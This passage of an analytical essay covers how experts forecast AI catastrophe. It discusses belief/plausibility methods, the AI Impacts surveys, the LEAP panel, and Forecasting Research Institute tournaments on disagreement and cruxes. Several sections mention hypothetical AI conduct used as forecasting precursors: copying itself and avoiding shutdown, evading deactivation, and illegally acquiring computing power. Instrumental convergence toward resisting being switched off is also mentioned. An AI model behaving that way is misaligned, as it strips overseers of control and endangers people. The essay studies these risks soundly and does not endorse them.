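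The forecaster still needs a rule for choosing. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed several. One is to judge each option by its worst expected result over the whole set, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also uses. In the earlier example of a precaution that costs 9 and saves 100, with probabilities from 1% to 18%, buying is again the better choice under this rule. A more permissive rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the set. It allows either choice here, because skipping the precaution is better at 1% and buying it is better at 18%. Reporting a set therefore moves part of the disagreement from the forecast to the decision rule, where people can at least argue openly about how cautious to be.

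Caution doesn't automatically favour restricting AI, since restrictions could have bad worst cases too. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether such policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The case for a policy that passes both tests doesn't depend on anybody's p(doom), but for some important choices, such as whether to stop development, there may be no option that passes both.

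### Belief and plausibility

*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* gives one reason to keep ignorance apart from randomness, using the example of two satellites on a collision course. Giving each satellite a random push makes their paths vary more, so they may well miss each other, whereas measuring the paths less accurately leaves the danger unchanged. Yet a calculation that treats both kinds of uncertainty alike can produce a lower probability of collision in either case.

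In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Your confidence that a star will come up can be 1/6, because only one face certainly has a star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars. If asked for a probability, you might answer 1/3, the share of the faces you have seen that have a star.

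Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility, two terms from a branch of mathematics known as evidence theory. For a catastrophe, he would ask experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that it will happen (*C*), their certainty that it won't (*N*), and their ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and he calculates the probability as

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

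For the die, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives a probability of 1/3. He then shows that experts in very different states of mind can all state a probability of 25%:

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and puts the probability of a catastrophe at about 25%. The expert in the second row also says 25%, but based on very little evidence, which leans against a catastrophe by three to one. A policymaker might reasonably act on the first expert's estimate, but pay for more research after hearing the second's.

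The method can also show where forecasters disagree. Lohn considers a sceptical group that put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and a concerned group that put it at 25%. Both might have a Belief of 0.0005, with a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. They would then agree about how strong the case for extinction is and disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different Beliefs.

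His formula for probability ignores *I*, which amounts to assuming that what you don't know resembles what you do. That is reasonable for the unseen faces of a die if nothing distinguishes them from the others. But an expert with very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would get a probability of 100%. Another common conversion splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, and would turn the second row of the table into almost exactly 50%. Three numbers are therefore more informative than one, but converting them back into a probability still requires choosing a prior.

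The result of combining experts' estimates is just as sensitive to what their numbers mean. Suppose two independent experts say 15% and 20%. If both mean that they have some evidence for a catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. If they mean that the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, discards the combinations in which they contradict each other and gives a Belief of about 0.04. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 with a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that such differences are an important shortcoming, and that experts answering his questions must still quantify the unknowable. He recommends the questions mainly as a better way to communicate risk.

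Belief and Plausibility are often the lowest and highest probabilities that a credal set gives an outcome. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states that a set of distributions can represent lower probabilities and belief functions. But Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility can stop being such bounds once someone has combined the judgments of experts who disagree.

### Agreeing in advance on what would count

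These methods describe a disagreement but don't reduce it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* ends by proposing that rival forecasters reduce it by looking for an observable event that both expect to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. They would also have to agree beforehand on which way each would update if it happened. Otherwise, one might treat it as the start of a disaster and the other as a useful warning.

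Suppose that Anna and Ben agree that the high-risk framework gives such an event a 60% chance by 2030 and the low-risk framework gives it 5%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 12 to 1 in favor of the high-risk framework. If the frameworks' own probabilities of extinction stay at 50% and 1%, Anna's probability of extinction then rises from 40% to 49% and Ben's from 6% to 29%. If the event doesn't happen, hers falls to 32% and his to 3%. The gap between them shrinks from 34 percentage points to 20 if the event happens and to 29 if it doesn't. One event doesn't bring them to the same number, but it gives them some evidence about who is right without their having to wait for a catastrophe.

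Sarma and colleagues recommend similar triggers for governments. They think officials who had planned for AGI to arrive late should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if more than half of AI research becomes substantially automated. They also advise planning for plausible, serious scenarios before anyone agrees on their probabilities, as defence planners do for wars.

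Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of measurable milestones because these come often enough for forecasters to build up a relevant record, and because preparing for economic disruption is less drastic than halting AI development. But a milestone that is easy to check may be a poor measure of what people care about. In 2024 more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because a system that passes exams may still be unable to do a job. They prefer forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI, though these are harder to define. Forecasters looking for shared precursors face the same choice between events that are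 easy to verify and events that would change their minds.

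## How far surveyed experts agree, with each other and with themselves

The many surveys of AI researchers about AGI and extinction can serve as rough tests of reproducibility. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016 with almost the same questions. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

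### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts sends its survey to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences or journals. Its main timeline question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question is about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone chooses to do it.

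Each respondent pairs three probabilities with three dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 50%. The last column is the median probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Extinction or disempowerment |
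|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the earlier results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and those of the latest round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The closest question in 2016 was about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), such as human extinction. The median answer was also 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

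The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months. ChatGPT came out during those months, so researchers had good reason to change their minds, but their forecasts for nearer events hardly changed. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, most of them expected within about ten years. The average date moved just one year earlier, and the dates for 11 tasks moved later. The same news had a much larger effect on dates that were decades away, which suggests that respondents held those dates less firmly.

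About nine in ten of the people invited to the latest round didn't answer. Of those who did, 51% put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If nothing is known about the rest, Manski's method, from the polling example in the previous section, implies that anywhere from about 5% to 95% of everyone invited would give a probability that high.

Some evidence suggests that the people who answered were not very unusual. The invitations concealed the topic, and AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.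 This makes a large bias less likely, but people of the same age and country can still differ in how much they worry about AI. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, surveyed experts forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, for 2047, but full automation of labour for 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and it was 56 years in 2024. These forecasts seem inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, or at least not much later.

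AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be explained by more cautious people happening to answer the one about occupations. A bookmaker could exploit a person who held both of the group's forecasts, just as they could exploit the forecaster who thought AGI more likely by 2030 than by 2035. But each respondent may have been consistent, since different people answered the two questions.

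Random assignment shows that the difference comes from what people were asked, but not which part of the question caused it. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking about a specific job that is hard to automate may have made them more cautious. The word "occupation" may also have made respondents think of physical work in a way that "task" did not, or of employers actually replacing people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Testing these explanations would require changing one feature of the questions at a time.

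Anyone who quotes "the experts' date" for human-level AI is therefore choosing between two dates more than 50 years apart, and most people quote the earlier one.

### Years and probabilities

A second experiment within the surveys is cleaner because everyone forecasts the same event. A random half of the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled distribution would give the same one in either format. In 2023, the first half's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years, and the second half's put it at 34.

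AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight. Its headline date would have been about 2040 using only the first and about 2057 using only the second. This 17-year difference is larger than the much-discussed 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues found the same effect of format in earlier rounds and don't know which format is more accurate.

That change was still real. Each round mixed the two formats in the same way, so the effect of the format roughly cancels out when rounds are compared. Even the format that produced longer waits gave a shorter one in 2023 than the 37 years the two formats combined had given in 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' expectations have moved than of what those expectations are.

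### Four questions about extinction

In 2023 each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, again at random:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The deadline lowered the mean slightly, as it should. The third probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, but its mean was about three points higher and its median was twice as high. If the wording made no difference, random groups of this size would produce such a gap in means less than once in a hundred tries. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern in smaller groups. The pattern resembles the conjunction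 fallacy, in which people judge a story more probable after a plausible detail is added, although the extra detail cannot make it more probable.

The medians exaggerate this effect. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. The same caution applies to the doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024. On the general question about AI advances, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

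Almost everyone also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome an average of 9%. The same people each answered one of the three direct questions, and those averages were 14% to 19%, even though assuming HLMI should, if anything, have made extinction more likely. The median for the fourth question was also 5%, so most of the difference comes from people with high estimates. Grace considers the finding robust because all four questions gave medians of 5% or 10%. Those medians support the claim that a typical respondent sees a risk of at least 5%, but the average depends considerably on the question.

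Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The four questions can't test this objection, since all mention extinction and none offers other risks for comparison. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that comparisons could matter enormously. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways, and the answers differed nearly a millionfold. Graduates who saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers would be less easily swayed, because they are used to numbers and because those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. Showing the same odds to a random half of the researchers would test this.

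Answers also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers with an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that seems nearly certain. But a survey of concerns and a survey of probabilities can give readers opposite impressions of the same profession.

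### How wide the disagreement is

Hanania's article in the first section gave quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the December 2024 survey. Portfolio's figures support the 10% and the 25%, since 51% of respondents across the three extinction questions answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. Portfolio gives no lower quartile, so the 1% rests on Hanania's reading of the results. If he is right, the odds at the upper quartile are 33 times those at the lower.

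The spread of answers did not narrow from 2022 to 2023, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. On the general question about AI advances, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in both years. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. But a stable spread would be expected if both worried and unworried respondents saw the new models as weak evidence about extinction, since weak evidence changes log-odds only slightly.

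Few AI researchers think they disagree a lot with their peers about timelines. Asked in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Some of the differences are regional. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The two groups may know different things about AI progress, but it is at least as likely that they learned different attitudes to technology.

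### The same people three years later

Some of the group's answers are very stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. But a stable median doesn't mean that individuals repeat their answers. The median could have stayed the same even if half of them had doubled their estimates and the other half had halved theirs.

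For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed respondents from 2016 in late 2019. They could compare HLMI forecasts from 49 people, and that group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, for a slightly different definition of HLMI.

The move of 14 years was not statistically significant. It is plausible that individual dates typically shift by 50 years in one direction or the other, since many of them lie in the next century. If so, the average shift of 49 people would have a margin of error of about 14 years either way. The result is therefore consistent with no change in the group's forecast, and also with a forecast of HLMI almost thirty years later than before. The second survey was also not a fair repetition, because three years of AI research separated the two answers.

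### Why experts differ about p(doom)

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

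Many of the experts didn't know the arguments behind the high estimates. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

Unconcerned experts might worry more if they read more about how AI could go wrong, in which case part of the disagreement is a difference in evidence. But the causation could also run the other way. Someone who already finds AI frightening is more likely to read about its risks, and an expert who thinks the study of those risks is speculative has little reason to learn its vocabulary. A survey can't separate these explanations.

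### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, set up a more ambitious survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions over three years and explain their reasons in writing. Many of the questions have deadlines soon enough for the forecasts to be scored.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and roughly half from the uncertainty each expert stated. Even if the experts agreed perfectly, their combined forecast would therefore still be very uncertain. For example, two experts' best guesses for a milestone might be 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each expert's own distribution would have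 a variance of 100, and the disagreement between them would add another 100. If they came to agree on 2045 but stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall only from about 14 years to 10.

Experts can disagree widely even on a fairly concrete question. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. The middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 81%.

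The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, as judged by most of the panel. The median expert gave this condition an 80% chance. Someone who held both median expert views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (half of 80%), so their unconditional date for a 50% chance would be later than 2050.

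The expert panel's date is eight years later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, even though the panel answered more than a year after that survey and its definition leaves out physical work. But the panel's definition sets a higher standard for quality, so the two dates alone don't show that the groups disagree.

The panel also forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with 80% success on a benchmark run by the research organisation METR. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The median forecasts for the longest tasks AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR added a new Anthropic model to its results while the survey was still open, so later respondents had evidence that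 earlier ones lacked.

For catastrophes, the institute asked about an event in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The Greek site Insider.gr, drawing on a Bloomberg article, reports the medians:

| By | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters expected AI to arrive earlier than the experts did on both timeline questions, so expecting slower progress can't explain their lower estimates of risk. They may have been more confident that people would react in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not.

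Both groups' probabilities roughly doubled when they assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. Under that assumption, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

In another question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked the experts what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest to reality. The question can be scored without an objective measure of "rapid" because the panel's later votes determine the answer. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a probability. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the blogger titotal published a detailed account of the mistake.

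An expert could say 23% because they see a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone votes for the rapid scenario. Another could be certain that progress will be moderate, and so give rapid progress a probability of zero, but still say 23% because they expect about a quarter of their colleagues to exaggerate. The institute accepted this point and revised its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

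## Experiments in bringing opposed forecasters together

Surveys don't show how much experts would still disagree after sharing their evidence and arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Both times, most of the disagreement about AI remained.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 169 forecasters. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then combined the teams so that the two kinds of forecaster had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at another team's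 forecasts and reasons and could revise its own. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

These were the median forecasts for AI at the end:

| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| the death of a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 3% | 0.38% |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the whole tournament. The size of the gap between superforecasters and experts also depends on which experts take part. On a similar question in the 2026 LEAP survey, the superforecasters' median was almost the same as in the tournament, but the experts' median was less than half that of the tournament's experts.

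The two groups often agreed more about the near future. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

Critics doubted that the tournament had tested persuasion properly, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collect several of their complaints in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that some of the "AI experts" might make robot arms. One participant said that discussion within teams had dwindled. Another, Peter McCluskey, had spent so much time among people worried about AI that he arrived unprepared to explain his view to anyone who wasn't.

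### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters now for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. For example, a forecaster who answers *r* when the median answer of a separate panel is *m* might receive a penalty of (*r* − *m*)².

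This is meant to make you study the evidence. If you know only that the panel's members are skilled and trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict their answer is to try to get it right yourself.

But the formula doesn't include the outcome. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, each person does best by saying 5%, and the same is true of 1% or 40%. If you believe the probability is 0.1% but think the panel's median is equally likely to be 2% or 4%, your best answer is 3%, thirty times what you believe. You would also lose money by using evidence that the panel hasn't seen, such as an unpublished test result.

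Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards a kind of reproducibility. It rewards accuracy only if the panel is good at the question being asked, and the members of a panel skilled at short-range questions can still share an error about the risk of extinction.

Asking people to predict others' forecasts as well as give their own at least tests how well they know their opponents' views. In the tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. That error is only weak evidence about whether their own forecasts were wrong.

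### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Here an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

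The participants argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century could be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

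| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The odds implied by the concerned group's median fell from 333 times those implied by the sceptical group's median to 208 times. The gap in log-odds, the better measure when one side is near zero, shrank by only 8%.

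The changes in forecasts overstate the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of the political and public response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to talk about regulation. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

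The sceptics' individual forecasts were not very stable either. One reasoned that there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so it must already be too low. This is sound, because a coherent forecaster's credence today must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. The sceptic raised the forecast tenfold, later changed it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and finished at a hundred times the original number. Another sceptic, who had been forecasting 0.2%, worked through a series of questions that break the risk into steps and got about a hundredth of that figure, but lowered their forecast only to 0.1%.

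Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things after 2030, or disagreed about how to reason.

### Did the groups understand each other?

At the end, the participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's lists of sceptical arguments matched the sceptics' own quite closely: extinction needs many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for the risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly listed fast progress, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and the pressure on companies to be careless as the concerned group's arguments.

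But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of their opponents left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. This was arguably the main difference between the groups, so the sceptics may have understood the individual arguments without seeing why the other side started from such a high probability. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

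Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, though the results count heavily against the simplest version of this explanation, that the superforecasters had never encountered the arguments, because those in the study spent a median of 80 hours on them.

### How to score a crux

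A crux is a question whose answer would change a forecaster's probability for a larger question. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

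In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and would raise her probability of catastrophe to 28% if it did. Her probability if it doesn't must then be

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

Her forecast has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3 points. The expected rise and fall cancel out, as they must for a coherent forecaster, but the average size of the change is 5.6 points.

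The project's score, called the value of information, uses logarithms in place of percentage points, so that going from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than going from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the old probability and *q* is the new one, the size of the change is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

and the score is the average of this over the two possible answers. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's crux scores 0.0045. A crystal ball that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of a crystal ball. That sounds negligible for something that would move her by more than five points on average, and it was about as good as the concerned group's best cruxes. When each participant's own best question counted, the median was about 5% for the concerned group and nearly 10% for the sceptics.

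A second score measures how much a crux would bring two people together. It weighs their disagreement after each answer by how likely they think that answer is, and compares the result with their disagreement now. The best crux on this score was whether METR or a similar group of testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade being deactivated. Here are the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the pseudonyms that the project gave them:

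| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 22%. With that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Under the logarithmic version of the score, the reduction is about 5%.

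If the testers find these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake's view will hardly change. They will move closer only if the testers don't find them and Yael becomes less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to the finding than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

The sceptics' low forecasts limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a one-in-ten chance of ever moving to 1%, or more than a one-in-200 chance of ever moving to 20%. People who are far apart can still have a nearly perfect crux. Suppose Alice gives extinction 1% and Bob gives it 40%, but both say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, and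 finding out would remove 99% of their disagreement. The participants looked for such a question for eight weeks and didn't find one, which is fairly good evidence that no single event by 2030 explains the dispute. A combination of events might explain more, but nobody gave forecasts for combinations.

The answers to some questions would be expected to widen the gap between the two groups. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Both groups think this is unlikely, and if it doesn't happen, the concerned group will be slightly more worried. For the middle pair on this question, the expected disagreement grows by about 10%.

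Participants disagreed even about whether some evidence should raise or lower the estimated risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth to mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others took it to mean that dangerous AI was close. Both views had supporters in each group.

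### Agreement about the long run

The groups had nearly the same expectations about AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and they thought people might well decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

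They also gave similar forecasts for a broad class of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in median self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median probability of at least one bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
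| Over the whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Part of the dispute is therefore about timing. One sceptic said that their view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. But timing can't explain the whole dispute, because the class mixes very different futures, and two groups can both give it roughly a third while worrying about different ones. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. For a future in which people deliberately use AI to make life miserable, such as a surveillance state, the sceptics gave 4% and the concerned group 2%.

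The disagreement about risk before 2100 also did not depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant gave a 32% probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

### Different standards of evidence

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would continue to live safely beside something more intelligent, since many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

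A concerned participant, under the pseudonym Teshi, described the two habits of thought as "default-success" and "default-failure". To illustrate with invented numbers, if four things must go wrong for extinction, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.16%. If three things must go right for survival, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 27%. None of these inputs seems unreasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' medians.

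The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments more than the concerned group did. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to make of this. One pointed out that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, since otherwise it might be special pleading. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because precedent favours the opposite view, so the concerned group may rely on theory because of what they are predicting rather than how they generally think. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of accurate forecasters is a strong sign that it is too weak. Finding out who is right would require running the same experiment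 on another subject, which the institute lists among its ideas for future research.

### Who took part

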